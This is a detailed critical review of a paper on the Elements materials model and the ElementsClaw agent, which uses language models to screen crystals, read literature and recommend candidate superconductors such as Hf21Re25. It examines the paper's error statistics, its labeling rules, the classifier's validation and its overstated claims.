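The choice between adding and averaging the atoms' contributions matters because one crystal has many valid descriptions. A crystallographer can describe the same metal with a cell of six atoms or a doubled cell of twelve. If the model added the contributions, it would predict twice the Tc for the doubled cell, but averaging them gives the same Tc for both.

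Superconductivity is a collective state of all the paired electrons, so an atom has no critical temperature of its own and y_i has no direct physical meaning. But y_i can still carry information about the whole crystal, because each atom's features reflect its surroundings after twelve layers of the network.

Li and colleagues start the fine-tuning from the pretrained network, including most of the output stage that previously predicted energies. They replace only the last step of that stage, so that it produces ten numbers instead of one. They then train the model for 400 passes through the training data.

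### Accuracy against calculated values

To test the model, Li and colleagues set aside a random 20% of the crystals with superconducting properties. They also trained two versions from scratch to separate the effect of pretraining from that of size. The table shows the average errors:

| Property | 28 million parameters, no pretraining | 1 billion, no pretraining | 1 billion, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
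| Tc, predicted directly (K) | 1.60 | 1.26 | 0.98 |
| Tc, from predicted λ and ω_log (K) | 1.62 | 1.39 | 1.16 |
| λ | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| ω_log | 29.8 | 26.2 | 23.8 |
| Seebeck coefficient, positive carriers (μV/K) | 60.8 | 48.8 | 32.8 |

For models of the same size, pretraining cuts the error in Tc by 22%, from 1.26 K to 0.98 K. Making the network 36 times larger without pretraining reduces the error by about as much. The benefit of pretraining is fairly convincing, because every property improves and the two large models differ only in pretraining. It also shows that learning about energies and forces helps a model predict superconductivity.

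For the second row of the table, the model predicts λ and ω_log, and the formula converts them into a Tc. This more physical route does slightly worse than predicting Tc directly. A likely reason is that the exponential in the formula magnifies small errors in λ, as the worked example shows.

The paper's main text gives an error of 0.992 K and an R² of 0.816. Perfect predictions would have an R² of 1, and always guessing the average Tc would score 0. Elements-T accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in calculated Tc between crystals, which is a good result for a model that skips the vibration calculation.

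The test is probably easier than a real search because it uses a random split. A test crystal may have near relatives in the training set, such as the same structure with one element swapped for its neighbour in the periodic table, whereas a search for new materials has to go further from known examples. It is also unclear how many crystals were used to measure the error in Tc. The methods section lists Tc values only for the JARVIS set, which would leave about 245 crystals for testing, but an appendix also counts the DFT-EPC structures as Tc data, which would raise the number to about 1,900.

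The model does best on cubic crystals and somewhat worse on the less symmetric triclinic, monoclinic and orthorhombic ones. Li and colleagues suggest that it uses the symmetry. Its training data may also include more cubic examples, since crystals with five atoms or fewer per cell are often highly symmetric.

### Accuracy against measured values

The publicised accuracy of "within 1 K" is the 0.98 K in the table above, which compares predictions with calculated values. Those calculated values contain errors, so predictions can be much further from laboratory measurements. Among the 66 known superconductors that ElementsClaw later found in the literature, predicted and measured Tc differ by about 5 K on average.

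Li and colleagues ran a separate test on measured temperatures, using only the ordered structures in SuperCon3D. *Learning Superconductivity from Ordered and Disordered Material Structures* (2024) introduced this dataset. Chen, Peng and colleagues started with 11,949 superconductors from SuperCon and matched them by composition, symmetry and cell size to structures in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database. After adding hydrogen-rich compounds from the literature, they had 1,578 entries with both a structure and a measured Tc.

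For this test, they retrained the model on measured values of Tc. The version that screened crystals for ElementsClaw was not trained on them, so the test measures how well the network can learn from experiments and is only indirect evidence of how good the screening was. They split the data into ten parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other nine. Adding calculated values of Tc to the training reduced the average error in the logarithm of Tc from 0.732 to 0.703 and raised R² from 0.505 to 0.548.

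What an error of 0.703 means depends on the base of the logarithm. In base 10 it would be a factor of 5, and with natural logarithms it is a factor of 2. The label "logK" leaves this open, but the scores themselves all but settle it. An average error and an R² together set a minimum for how widely the data are spread:

standard deviation ≥ average error / √(1 − R²)

For the most accurate method that Chen and colleagues tested on ordered crystals, this gives 0.578 / √0.173 = 1.39. If the logarithm were base 10, a typical superconductor in the set would lie a factor of 25 above or below the middle value. With a middle value of 10 K, that would be 250 K or 0.4 K, which is far too wide a spread. With natural logarithms the factor is 4, which is plausible. So the logarithm is almost certainly natural, and the retrained Elements is typically wrong by a factor of 2. For a prediction of 6 K, a typical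 measured value would be 3 K or 12 K.

| Model, tested on ordered crystals | Error in ln Tc | Typical factor | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.578 | 1.8 | 0.827 |
| SODNet | 0.622 | 1.9 | 0.595 |
| Elements, with calculated Tc | 0.703 | 2.0 | 0.548 |
| Elements, without it | 0.732 | 2.1 | 0.505 |
| ALIGNN | 0.755 | 2.1 | 0.479 |
| SchNet | 0.891 | 2.4 | 0.401 |

Li and colleagues write that Elements surpasses "all competing baselines", but they leave out the top two rows, SODNet and a support vector machine. Both rows come from Chen and colleagues, who developed SODNet. The support vector machine is a much older and simpler method that here uses a fixed list of features describing each crystal. The omission is hard to explain as an oversight, because Wenbing Huang and Rui Jiao co-wrote both papers. Five of the seven rival scores that Li and colleagues list match those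 in the earlier paper to the last digit, so the tests appear comparable. The scores vary by roughly 0.1 between rounds of testing, so the order of the top three models could change with another split of the data. Still, the results do not support a claim that Elements leads on measured temperatures.

*Siamese Foundation Models for Crystal Structure Prediction* (2025) describes DAO-P, a network that comes close to Elements in accuracy with a different approach. It was trained on 1,017 ordered superconductors with known structures. A companion model generated structures for another 748 that had only a formula, and adding these to the training data reduced the error from 0.761 to 0.714, in a test with five rounds instead of ten. With so few measured examples, more data may help as much as a larger network.

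A factor of 2 may overstate the error for the metals that ElementsClaw looks for, because SuperCon3D covers a much wider range of materials. According to its *Supplementary Materials* (2024), the dataset includes cuprates, iron-based compounds and hydrogen-rich superconductors, and its most common elements are oxygen, copper, lanthanum, barium and yttrium. No separate score for conventional metals is available.

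### Materials the method cannot judge

Elements-T is unreliable for cuprates and iron-based superconductors. The formula assumes that vibrations bind the electrons into pairs, so in these two families it would give the wrong Tc even if the DFT calculation were perfect.

DFT also has a more basic error in cuprates. Its standard functionals treat each electron as moving through a smooth average of all the others, but electrons on copper atoms repel one another so strongly that they can get stuck, one per atom. This makes La2CuO4, the parent compound of the first cuprate superconductors, an insulator. Standard calculations usually predict a metal instead, so a model trained on them starts from the wrong electronic structure.

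The iron-based compounds are metals, and DFT describes them somewhat better, but the coupling it gives is too weak to explain their Tc. For LaFeAsO, calculations give a λ of about 0.2, for which the formula predicts a Tc of practically zero, yet the material superconducts at 26 K when fluorine replaces some of the oxygen. Elements-T would probably miss a new member of this family.

With magnetic elements, the model tends to make the opposite mistake and predict superconductivity where there is none. The two electrons in a conventional pair have opposite spins, so they act like tiny magnets pointing in opposite directions. A magnetic atom pushes the two spins differently and tends to break the pair. The formula has no term for this, and the people who build the datasets often avoid magnetic materials. *High-Throughput DFT-Based Discovery of Next Generation Two-Dimensional (2D) Superconductors*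 (2022), a companion search in JARVIS, kept only "metallic, nonmagnetic" candidates. Such data contains few or no examples of magnetism destroying superconductivity for a model to learn from. Li and colleagues attribute the failure of Zr2VRe3, which had a high predicted Tc, to its magnetic vanadium atoms.

The same weakness probably affects many of the agent's other suggestions. On one shortlist of 53 candidates, 15 contain rare-earth elements that are often magnetic, such as terbium, neodymium and dysprosium. One of them, TbRe2, has a predicted Tc of 8.6 K. Terbium is chemically very similar to lutetium, which is not magnetic, so a model that doesn't account for magnetism would predict similar behavior for their compounds. A few compounds of magnetic rare earths do superconduct, but these candidates deserve less trust than their scores alone would justify.

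Training on measurements avoids some of these problems, because a measured Tc includes the effects of magnetism and repulsion even if no one can calculate them. Chen and colleagues tested SODNet on seven recently discovered superconductors outside its training set. It predicted 7.9 K for the iron-based compound LaFeSiO0.9, which has a measured Tc of 10 K. It did badly on titanium under extreme pressure, predicting 8.5 K instead of 26 K. Such a model can work for a new member of a known family, but its training data offer little guidance on a material unlike any they contain.

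Elements also can't make predictions for disordered superconductors, because it needs one definite element at every atomic site. More than half the structures in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database are disordered. Cuprates usually become superconducting only after chemists replace some of their atoms or change the amount of oxygen. SODNet represents a site shared by several elements by mixing the numbers that describe each element in proportion to how often it occurs there. When Chen and colleagues added disordered crystals to the training data, SODNet also became more accurate on ordered crystals, with its error falling from 0.622 to 0.584.

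## How the agent uses its tools and reads the literature

Elements-T predicts a critical temperature for any ordered crystal, but it has no record of whether anyone has already tested the crystal for superconductivity. In ElementsClaw, language models run the Elements tools, read research papers about the most promising crystals and sort those crystals into superconductors, non-superconductors and untested materials.

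### The OpenClaw framework

Li and colleagues built the agent on OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that connects a language model to other software. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released it in November 2025. People mostly use it as a personal assistant. According to Fortune (2026), it runs on the user's own computer, connects to email, calendars and messaging apps, and can regularly check email or make reservations. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reports that early users called it "AI with hands" because it works directly with files and programs. By March 2026, China's biggest cloud companies, including Alibaba's, had adopted OpenClaw or something based on it.

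OpenClaw has no language model of its own and contains nothing about superconductors. It runs a loop:

1. The user types a request, and OpenClaw sends it to a language model along with a description of the available tools.
2. The model replies with text, which can include a command to run a tool, such as Elements-T on a particular crystal.
3. OpenClaw runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation.
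4. The model reads the result and chooses another step or gives its answer.

OpenClaw also keeps a memory of what the agent has done so far, which is useful in a search with many stages.

Li and colleagues gave this general assistant four tools made from Elements, plus a module that retrieves and reads papers. The agent also uses standard materials software, including matminer, which turns a chemical formula into a list of numerical features, and pymatgen, which compares a compound's energy with those of competing materials.

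A tool does one job, while a skill is a stored procedure for using tools. OpenClaw's *Creating skills*, the project's guide for users, defines a skill as a folder with a file of written instructions that teach the agent how and when to use its tools. ElementsClaw has two skills for judging whether a material superconducts:

| Step | The user gives a crystal structure | The user gives only a formula |
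|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elements-T predicts Tc | Elements-G generates a structure |
| 2 | Elements-C gives its confidence that the crystal superconducts, from 0 to 1 | Elements-E estimates the formation energy and the energy above hull |
| 3 | Elements-E estimates the formation energy | The structure passes if the first is below 0 and the second below 0.05 eV per atom |
| 4 | The agent reports a high-confidence superconductor if Tc is above 4 K and confidence above 0.5 | Elements-T and Elements-C assess the structure |

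A compound's formation energy is its energy minus that of its pure elements, so a negative value means that the elements release energy when they combine. Li and colleagues say that Elements-G calculates it in the first skill, which must be a mistake, because Elements-G only generates structures. The first skill also doesn't use the result, so an unstable crystal can still pass as a high-confidence superconductor. This matters little for a material that someone has already made, but more for one that exists only as a computer model.

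Neither skill uses the band gap, although Elements-T predicts it along with Tc. A large predicted gap would be a good reason to doubt a high predicted Tc.

Both skills are fixed rules that a short script could apply without a language model. The language model is more useful for requests that no stored procedure covers, and especially for reading papers.

### From 72,000 crystals to 1,524

The first search covered about 72,000 distinct crystal structures from two databases. One, the Materials Platform for Data Science (MPDS), collects experimentally determined structures. The other covers materials with a kagome lattice, a layer of atoms arranged in triangles that share corners. Physicists study these layers because they can give electrons unusual properties. Shifeng Jin, who supervised the laboratory work on ElementsClaw, helped compile the kagome database.

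Chemists have already made most of the materials in MPDS, so searching it mainly means looking for superconductors that nobody has tested, or that were tested in a paper the curators of superconductor databases missed.

Elements-T predicted a Tc above 4 K for 1,524 of the 72,000, or about 2%. This first filter did not use Elements-C, which Li and colleagues trained later on labels from the search.

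The agent read papers only about those 1,524. This kept the reading manageable but discarded any superconductor whose Tc the model had badly underestimated. For V2AlN, for example, Elements-T predicts 6.0 K, but the measured value is 15.7 K. An error of that size would exclude a superconductor with a Tc of 13 K. Nobody checked a sample of the rejected crystals, so the number of superconductors lost this way is unknown.

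### The rules for reading a paper

GPT-5.4 read the papers in two passes. In the first, it received one paper at a time with a text file giving the size and shape of the crystal's unit cell and the position of each atom. It had to determine whether the paper reported superconductivity in this material, whether the structure in the paper matched the file, and how the researchers made the sample.

In the second pass, it combined the answers from all the papers on a material into a record with seven fields: superconductivity, Tc, ease of synthesis, toxic elements, whether the structure comes from the experimental database, whether the formulas match, and a short note on the structure.

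Many of the instructions guard against particular misreadings, and they read as though someone had seen the model make these mistakes:

- A paper may mention the 39 K of magnesium diboride for comparison, and that is not the Tc of its own sample.
- The temperature at which a material becomes magnetic is not a superconducting transition.
- A SQUID is an instrument for measuring magnetism, so its use does not mean that the sample superconducts.
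- A file may list Nb6Sn2 where the paper has Nb3Sn, because the cell contains two copies of the formula.
- A calculated Tc without a measurement does not count.

GPT-5.4 may answer "yes" only if the paper describes the same polymorph as the file, meaning the same crystal structure as well as the same formula. Polymorphs can superconduct at different temperatures. The compound of zirconium, ruthenium and phosphorus, ZrRuP, superconducts at 11.6 K in its hexagonal form and at 3.7 K in an orthorhombic one. A different crystal system, a different structure type or a difference of more than 5% in the cell's dimensions rules out a match.

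This strictness makes the positive labels more trustworthy, but it also means that an "untested" material can be a known superconductor in another form. Li and colleagues later shortlist 53 candidates that they describe as unreported, but four of the formulas (NbRu, TaRu, TaBRu and BW) also appear in their list of known superconductors. The predicted temperatures differ between the two lists, so the structures presumably do too. A chemist who tries to make the untested form of one of these compounds could end up with the known one.

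If no paper reports testing a material for superconductivity, GPT-5.4 has to record that superconductivity has not been proved. It can record a "no" only if someone tested for superconductivity and did not find it. This rule is sensible because most papers on a metal's crystal structure never mention superconductivity.

A negative test rules out a superconducting transition only above the lowest temperature the experimenter reached. If a sample was cooled to 4.2 K in liquid helium, for example, it could still have a transition at 3 K. The seven-field record has no field for that lowest temperature, so a metal tested only down to 4.2 K gets the same label as one tested close to absolute zero.

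**Some insulators are ruled out without a test.** The prompt allows a separate answer, "n(common sense)", for materials that ordinary chemistry identifies as insulators. It covers:

- oxides of a single element in its most stable charge state, such as Al2O3;
- certain fluorides, such as Na3AlF6;
- salts such as phosphates, sulphates and carbonates;
- compounds of three or more elements, all in their most stable charge states and with the charges in balance, such as MgAl2O4.

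A list of exceptions covers the families in which superconductors are common, including alloys, nitrides, carbides, borides and copper oxides. Copper oxides need the exception because the cuprate parent compound La2CuO4 has balanced charges and would otherwise fall under the last rule.

The rules apply only to the exact compound, not to modified versions of it. Strontium titanate, SrTiO3, fits the last rule, and the pure crystal is indeed an insulator, but it superconducts below about 0.5 K when chemists add electrons.

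**The furnace has to be an ordinary one.** The model also judges whether a laboratory with standard equipment could make the material. Li and colleagues set a temperature limit for each method:

| Method | Highest temperature |
|---|---|
| Heating in open air | 1,600 °C |
| Heating in flowing oxygen | 1,150 °C |
| Heating in a sealed quartz tube | 1,200 °C |
| Melting with an electric arc | 3,000 °C |
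| Reaction in hot water under pressure | 210 °C |

A material fails if it needs a pressure above 5 GPa. Compounds containing beryllium, mercury or thallium count as toxic. The list omits arsenic, cadmium and lead, which are also toxic.

Feasibility and superconductivity are separate fields, so a material that fails the feasibility test can still count as a known superconductor. The agent's list of recovered superconductors includes at least six high-pressure phases, among them the hydrides PrH9, NdH9 and BaH12, which nobody could make with the equipment listed in the table.

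### How often the model missed a superconductor

Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 three times over the whole set of materials and kept every positive and negative result from any run. People then checked all the positives, and a second language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed the materials that were still unverified. The final count was 158 superconductors, 385 non-superconductors and 981 materials with no verdict.

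| Search | Superconductors found, of 158 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 143 | 90.5% |
| Second run | 144 | 91.1% |
| Third run | 145 | 91.8% |
| All three together | 154 | 97.5% |

Repeating the search clearly helped, but less than it would have if the errors were independent. Each run missed 8 or 9% of the superconductors. With independent errors, all three runs would miss the same material about once in 1,400 cases, so the expected number of shared misses in a set of 158 is about 0.1. All three runs missed four materials: BW, Zr2Ir, V3Pb and CaSi2. Some materials are evidently hard for this model every time, and more runs would probably not have found them.

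Three of the four failed because the files and the papers described the same crystals using different unit cells. The files gave BW, Zr2Ir and CaSi2 in primitive cells, the smallest repeating units of a crystal, which are often skewed boxes. The papers used larger conventional cells, which authors usually prefer because the angles are more convenient, and which can contain two or more primitive cells. The lengths, angles and atom counts therefore all differed. The prompt warned about this conversion, but GPT-5.4 still failed to recognise the matches.

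Li and colleagues blame the model's weak spatial reasoning. They could have avoided much of the problem by giving this step to another program. Converting between cells is routine arithmetic, and pymatgen, which they used elsewhere, has a function that compares two structures regardless of the choice of cell. The language model would then only have to copy the numbers out of the paper.

The fourth compound, V3Pb, appears in a table in a textbook on superconductivity. GPT-5.4 had the text and did not extract the entry.

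The 97.5% is also a best case, because the 158 include only superconductors that at least one of the models found. If both models missed one, it is counted among the 981 and does not lower the score. LiGa2Rh is probably an example, since it is on the shortlist of 53 even though chemists reported in 2019 that it superconducts at about 2.4 K. Li and colleagues warn that the models may overlook preprints and papers in languages other than English. The field includes decades of Russian and Japanese work, so the models could miss many old measurements.

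The scores do not measure the opposite error, in which the model reports superconductivity that is not in the paper. Li and colleagues do not report how many of these false positives people removed by hand. Another group would need that number before using the method without human checkers.

The 385 negatives were checked less than the positives. Li and colleagues describe a hand check of the positives only, and the second model reviewed only unverified materials. Because they pooled the results of all three runs, one mistaken "no" could be enough to label a material negative. They also do not say how many of the 385 come from experiments rather than the common-sense rules. This matters because Elements-C was trained on these labels, and telling a metal from an insulating oxide is much easier than telling a superconducting metal from an ordinary one.

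### What the labels show about Elements-T

The labels provide a test of Elements-T against real experiments. All 1,524 materials had a predicted Tc above 4 K. Of the 543 with a verdict, 158 (29%) superconduct and, as far as anyone knows, the rest do not.

The share of materials that are superconductors rises with the predicted temperature, from 15.9% in the lowest band of predictions to 72.4% above 15 K, so Elements-T is useful for ranking materials. However, the top band may be small, since 72.4% could mean as few as 21 out of 29 materials.

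The test is less demanding than it looks. Elements-T learned from calculations on thousands of crystals, probably including simple, well-known ones such as NbC and NbN, and predicting Tc is easier for a crystal in its training data than for a new one. The test also has no labels for materials with a predicted Tc below 4 K. Without that comparison group, nobody can say how much better 29% is than the success rate of choosing at random from the two databases.

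The model tends to overestimate the critical temperature (Tc). Li and colleagues list predicted and measured values for 66 of the 158 superconductors, and the prediction is too high for 50 of them. The model predicts 33.8 K for one form of molybdenum nitride, which has a measured Tc of 5 K, and 21.3 K for SrC6, which has a measured Tc of 1.6 K. In 21 cases, the measured Tc is below 4 K, the threshold that the prediction had to pass.

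Some of this bias comes from the selection. Even if a model overestimates Tc as often as it underestimates it, a search that keeps only high predictions will collect more overestimates than underestimates, because overestimates are more likely to pass the threshold. The same will happen in any later search that picks the crystals with the highest predicted Tc.

The 29% may not hold for the 981 materials without a verdict. If it did, about 285 of them would be undiscovered superconductors. The true share could be lower, because physicists tend to test materials that look promising and to publish when they succeed. It could also be higher, because the common-sense rules had already moved many hopeless insulators out of the untested group. The labels alone don't show which effect is larger.

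### The 66 "missing" superconductors

Li and colleagues compared their 158 superconductors with the SuperCon3D database, which lacked 66 of them. They present these 66 as evidence that the agent can recover knowledge that existing databases have lost. Their conference abstract, *ElementsClaw*, features this claim prominently and describes the 66 as "missing from the standard SuperCon3D database".

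Physicists had not lost track of these materials. The list includes some of the best-known superconductors in the field:

| Material | Measured Tc | Predicted Tc | Superconductivity known since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nb3Al | 18.5 K | 11.5 K | 1950s |
| V3Ga | 15 K | 11.7 K | 1950s |
| NbN | 13.7 K | 14.6 K | 1940s |
| CaC6 | 11.5 K | 23.8 K | 2005 |
| LiGa2Ir | 2.9 K | 5.0 K | 2021 |

Engineers make single-photon detectors from NbN and have developed Nb3Al as a wire for strong magnets. CaC6, graphite with calcium between its layers, attracted wide attention in 2005 because its Tc was far above that of earlier compounds of this kind. Of the 66, 14 have a measured Tc above 10 K, and most are familiar carbides, nitrides and alloys.

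They are missing because SuperCon3D has only 1,578 entries. Chen and colleagues left out at least six in seven of the SuperCon materials they started from, usually because they could not match the record to a crystal structure. The dataset also dates from 2024, which is recent for something called "standard".

SuperCon itself has more than 33,000 records of measured temperatures, and it almost certainly includes NbN, Nb3Al, CaC6 and most of the other familiar compounds on the list. The most likely real gaps are recent discoveries such as LiGa2Ir or Rb2Mo3As3, which researchers reported in 2020. In their discussion, Li and colleagues write that the 66 are absent from SuperCon, but the comparison they describe does not support this, because they made it only with the smaller dataset, SuperCon3D.

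The 66 crystal structures cover only 62 formulas, since molybdenum nitride appears three times and two other compounds appear twice. One entry, KOs3O2, has the wrong formula. The paper Li and colleagues cite for it is about KOs2O6, a well-studied oxide that superconducts near 10 K. For V3Al, they cite a paper on inserting lithium into aluminium alloys, which is unlikely to contain the first measurement of its Tc.

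GPT-5.4 found 63 of the 66, and the other three (BW, V3Pb and CaSi2) came from the second review. The agent linked crystal structures to measured temperatures that had been scattered across papers going back to 1958. Models such as Elements need this kind of data, which is slow to collect by hand. The 66 entries would add about 4% to SuperCon3D.

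## Training the classifier and choosing which metals to make

Li and colleagues trained Elements-C on the 158 superconductors and 385 non-superconductors from the literature search, then used it to pick promising materials from the 981 that the search had left unclassified. They call this "autonomous self-evolution", meaning that the agent turns what it has read into a new tool. 赵 likewise writes in China Science Daily that the agent can evolve by itself once it finds new clues in the literature.

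The paper describes one round of fine-tuning on one set of labels, with no second round that adds laboratory results, such as the failure of Zr2VRe3, to the training data. GPT-5.4 and Elements-T remain unchanged. The published dialogue with the agent begins after Elements-C exists, so it doesn't show the agent deciding to train anything.

The extra tool does have a sound purpose. Because Elements-C learns from experiments, it could in principle reject a metal that Elements-T wrongly favours.

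### The training data

A network with a billion parameters can easily memorise 543 examples. To get more, Li and colleagues used the fact that databases often hold several entries for one compound, because laboratories report slightly different cell dimensions or atomic positions. They kept every entry:

| | Superconductors | Non-superconductors |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct compounds | 158 | 385 |
| Database entries | 1,138 | 2,026 |
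| Entries used for training | 983 | 1,865 |
| Entries held back for validation | 155 | 161 |

That makes about seven entries per superconductor and five per non-superconductor. The near-copies can train the network to give the same answer when the cell changes slightly, but they add almost no new chemistry. They also give the most weight to compounds that many groups have studied.

About nine-tenths of the compounds went into training and the rest into validation, with all entries for each compound in the same set. This was the right precaution, because a random split of the entries would have put near-copies of most validation crystals in the training set.

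For each crystal, Elements-C returns a score s, called a logit, which converts into the confidence p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

A score of 0 means a confidence of 0.5, and a score of 4 means 0.98. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy, averaged over the entries:

loss = −[ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

Here y is 1 for a superconductor and 0 for anything else. For a superconductor, a confidence of 0.99 adds 0.01 to the loss, 0.5 adds 0.69, and 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. The team trained the model for 20 passes through the data and kept the version with the lowest loss on the validation entries.

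### How far to trust the scores

On those validation entries, Elements-C made nine mistakes:

| | Superconductor | Non-superconductor |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to superconduct | 153 | 7 |
| Predicted not to | 2 | 154 |

The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, is 153/160, or 95.6%. Its recall, the share of superconductors it identifies, is 153/155, or 98.7%. The AUC is 0.99 in the text of the paper and 0.996 in the July announcement.

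The 316 entries amount to far fewer than 316 independent tests because they cover only about 54 compounds, a tenth of the 543. If the split took the same share of each class, about 16 of the 54 are superconductors and 38 are not. The two missed superconductors could be two entries for one compound, and the seven false alarms could come from one or two metals.

A model that misses 17% of superconductors would still classify all 16 correctly about one time in twenty, since 0.83 to the 16th power is 0.05. A perfect result on 155 independent superconductors would rule out, at the 5% level, any miss rate above about 2%. The AUC is also sensitive to single errors. Sixteen superconductors and 38 non-superconductors form 608 pairs, so one superconductor ranked halfway down the non-superconductors would lower the AUC by 0.03, which makes the third decimal in 0.996 meaningless.

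The team also used the same 316 entries to choose the best of about 20 versions of the model, and had no third set for a final test. This makes the score on those entries somewhat too high. The effect is probably modest, but measuring it would require new compounds.

Two features of the data make the task easier than a real search. Some of the negatives are probably obvious insulators, and Li and colleagues give no separate score for metals. The data split can also put closely related compounds on opposite sides. The known superconductors include both K2Cr3As3 and Rb2Cr3As3, which differ only in the alkali metal, and a network trained on one will easily classify the other.

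Elements-C predicted that 314 of the 981 untested materials, or 32%, would superconduct. If its validation error rates held for these materials, about nine in ten of the 314 would do so. That estimate is optimistic. Elements-C gave Zr2VRe3 a confidence of 0.986, as high as any material on the eventual shortlist, but when the team tested it in the laboratory, it was not a bulk superconductor. Li and colleagues cite this failure as a reason to build models like Elements-C, which learn from real outcomes instead of idealised physics, although Elements-C also wrongly predicted that Zr2VRe3 would superconduct.

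### From a map to zirconium and rhenium

The paper's supplement includes the dialogue that led from the 981 materials to a recommendation. It consists of five requests from an unnamed user and the agent's replies. The user first asked the agent to run Elements-C, which gave the 314 positives.

The user then asked for promising combinations of three elements and for a t-SNE map, a two-dimensional plot that places similar items close together. The agent described each material by numbers computed from its formula alone, such as averages of its elements' properties, and coloured each point by the classifier's score. Oxygen- and nitrogen-rich materials gathered at the upper left, and metals with high scores at the lower right.

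Li and colleagues see "a clear decision boundary" on this map, but it separates the classifier's own predictions, because nobody knows the correct classifications for these materials. The boundary suggests that Elements-C's predictions depend heavily on which elements are present. A much simpler model that uses only the formula might do nearly as well, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

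The agent next counted how many materials in the lower-right region contained each element. Zirconium came first with 37, ahead of boron with 36, silicon with 32 and rhenium with 27, and the agent suggested a closer look at zirconium compounds. Zirconium's lead over boron is too small to be meaningful. A raw count also favours elements that are common in the databases, so a fairer measure would be the share of all zirconium compounds that Elements-C rates positive.

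The user accepted zirconium and asked which partner element gave the highest average score with it. The agent ranked the partners:

| Partner of zirconium | Average score | Equivalent confidence | Compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhenium | 4.176 | 98.5% | 2 |
| Sulphur | 4.098 | 98.4% | 1 |
| Molybdenum | 3.851 | 97.9% | 3 |
| Osmium | 3.627 | 97.4% | 2 |

On this basis the agent called zirconium–rhenium the most promising direction. The evidence was two compounds, Zr2VRe3 and Zr21Re25, and a difference of about one percentage point between first and fourth place. A validation set of about 54 compounds is too small to show that such a difference is real. The comparison had large consequences, because all the compounds the team later announced contain rhenium.

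### Seven filters

In the fourth request, the user listed a series of filters, and the agent applied them to the 314 positives in order.

| Materials kept | Number left | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Rated positive by Elements-C | 314 | – |
| Not a known superconductor or non-superconductor | 273 | 41 |
| Not in the training set | 246 | 27 |
| No radioactive or toxic elements | 166 | 80 |
| Formula agrees with the official one (MPDS entries) | 146 | 20 |
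| Not a high-temperature or high-pressure form | 139 | 7 |
| Not purely theoretical or hard to synthesise | 139 | 0 |
| Confirmed by the Materials Project | 53 | 86 |

The first two filters removed 68 of the 314 materials. They should have removed none, because the 981 materials were supposed to have no label and the training set held only labeled materials. The 68 may be extra database entries for compounds that already had a label. If so, the 981 materials include fewer than 981 untested compounds.

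Li and colleagues do not say what share of the 41 known materials superconduct. Elements-C had rated all of them positive, so that share would have been a useful check on its precision.

The filter for difficult synthesis removed nothing, although judging feasibility was one of the language model's main tasks. The pressure filter just before it had probably removed some of the hard cases. The synthesis filter also let through Zr21Re25, which the team later passed over because of its "known synthetic difficulty".

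The largest cut came from checking candidates against the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals. The user required entries from MPDS to be listed there as experimentally observed, but entries from the kagome database only needed calculated energies that indicated stability. Most of the 53 are therefore probably compounds that chemists have already made, though whether they superconduct is still an open question.

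### Known formulas on the shortlist

The table compares the four shortlist entries that share a formula with a known superconductor:

| Formula | Crystal system of the known form | Measured Tc | Predicted Tc, known form | Predicted Tc, shortlist entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NbRu | tetragonal | 4.7 K | 10.2 K | 9.3 K |
| TaRu | tetragonal | 2.8 K | 8.1 K | 6.7 K |
| TaBRu | orthorhombic | 4.0 K | 6.8 K | 7.9 K |
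| BW | orthorhombic | 4.3 K | 8.9 K | 5.0 K |

The shortlist gives no crystal structures, so a reader cannot tell from it whether these are other polymorphs. The differing predictions do not prove that they are, because a slightly different cell for the same polymorph could also change the prediction, and the databases contain many such variants.

The evidence for a different polymorph is strongest for BW, tungsten boride, where the prediction falls by 44%. It also has a tetragonal form that is stable at lower temperatures. The user had asked the agent to remove high-temperature forms, so the shortlist entry is probably the tetragonal one.

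NbRu and TaRu are less clear. Both alloys are cubic when hot and distort in two steps as they cool, first to a tetragonal form and then to a less symmetric one, which may be the form on the shortlist. A sample cooled to a few kelvin has normally gone through both changes, so the "untested" form could be the one that physicists measured in the 1980s. For TaBRu, the two predictions are only about 1 K apart, and no published evidence resolves the question.

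Another entry looks like a false positive. Niobium phosphide, NbP, has a predicted Tc of 11 K and a confidence of 0.905. Physicists have studied its usual crystal form intensively since 2015 because a magnetic field raises its resistance enormously. They routinely cool it to about 2 K, so they would have noticed superconductivity at 11 K.

Like Elements-T, the classifier does not mark down compounds containing magnetic rare earths. It gives TbRe2 a confidence of 0.932, DyRe2 0.948 and NdRe2 0.951. Together with Zr2VRe3, these scores suggest that a few hundred labels were too few for the model to learn how magnetism affects superconductivity.

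### Three recommendations

For the last request, the user restricted the shortlist to materials containing zirconium or rhenium and asked for the three with the highest confidence. Fourteen materials qualified, and the agent named these three:

| Material | Confidence | Predicted Tc | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hf21Re25 | 0.986 | 6.9 K | MPDS |
| Zr2VRe3 | 0.986 | 11.1 K | kagome database |
| Zr21Re25 | 0.984 | 8.2 K | MPDS |

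Restricting the choice to zirconium and rhenium did not change this answer, because the same three have the highest confidence among all 53. But ranking by predicted Tc instead would have put Nb5N6, Zr2VRe3 and NbP in the top three and Hf21Re25 seventeenth.

Of the three, the team made Hf21Re25 and Zr2VRe3, but only Hf21Re25 is among the four announced superconductors. The other three superconductors came from later stages of the search, for which Li and colleagues have not published a comparable dialogue.

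### Who decided what

The five requests and the account of the laboratory work make it possible to assign most of the decisions:

| Decision | Made by |
|---|---|
| Screen the untested materials and map the results | user |
| Describe materials by their formula for the map | agent |
| Concentrate on zirconium | agent suggested it, user adopted it |
| Judge partner elements by their average score | user |
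| Name rhenium as the best partner | agent, by calculation |
| Choose the filters and their order | user |
| Decide which elements count as toxic | apparently the agent |
| Rank by confidence and take the top three | user |
| Drop Zr21Re25 | researchers |
| Make and measure the samples | researchers |

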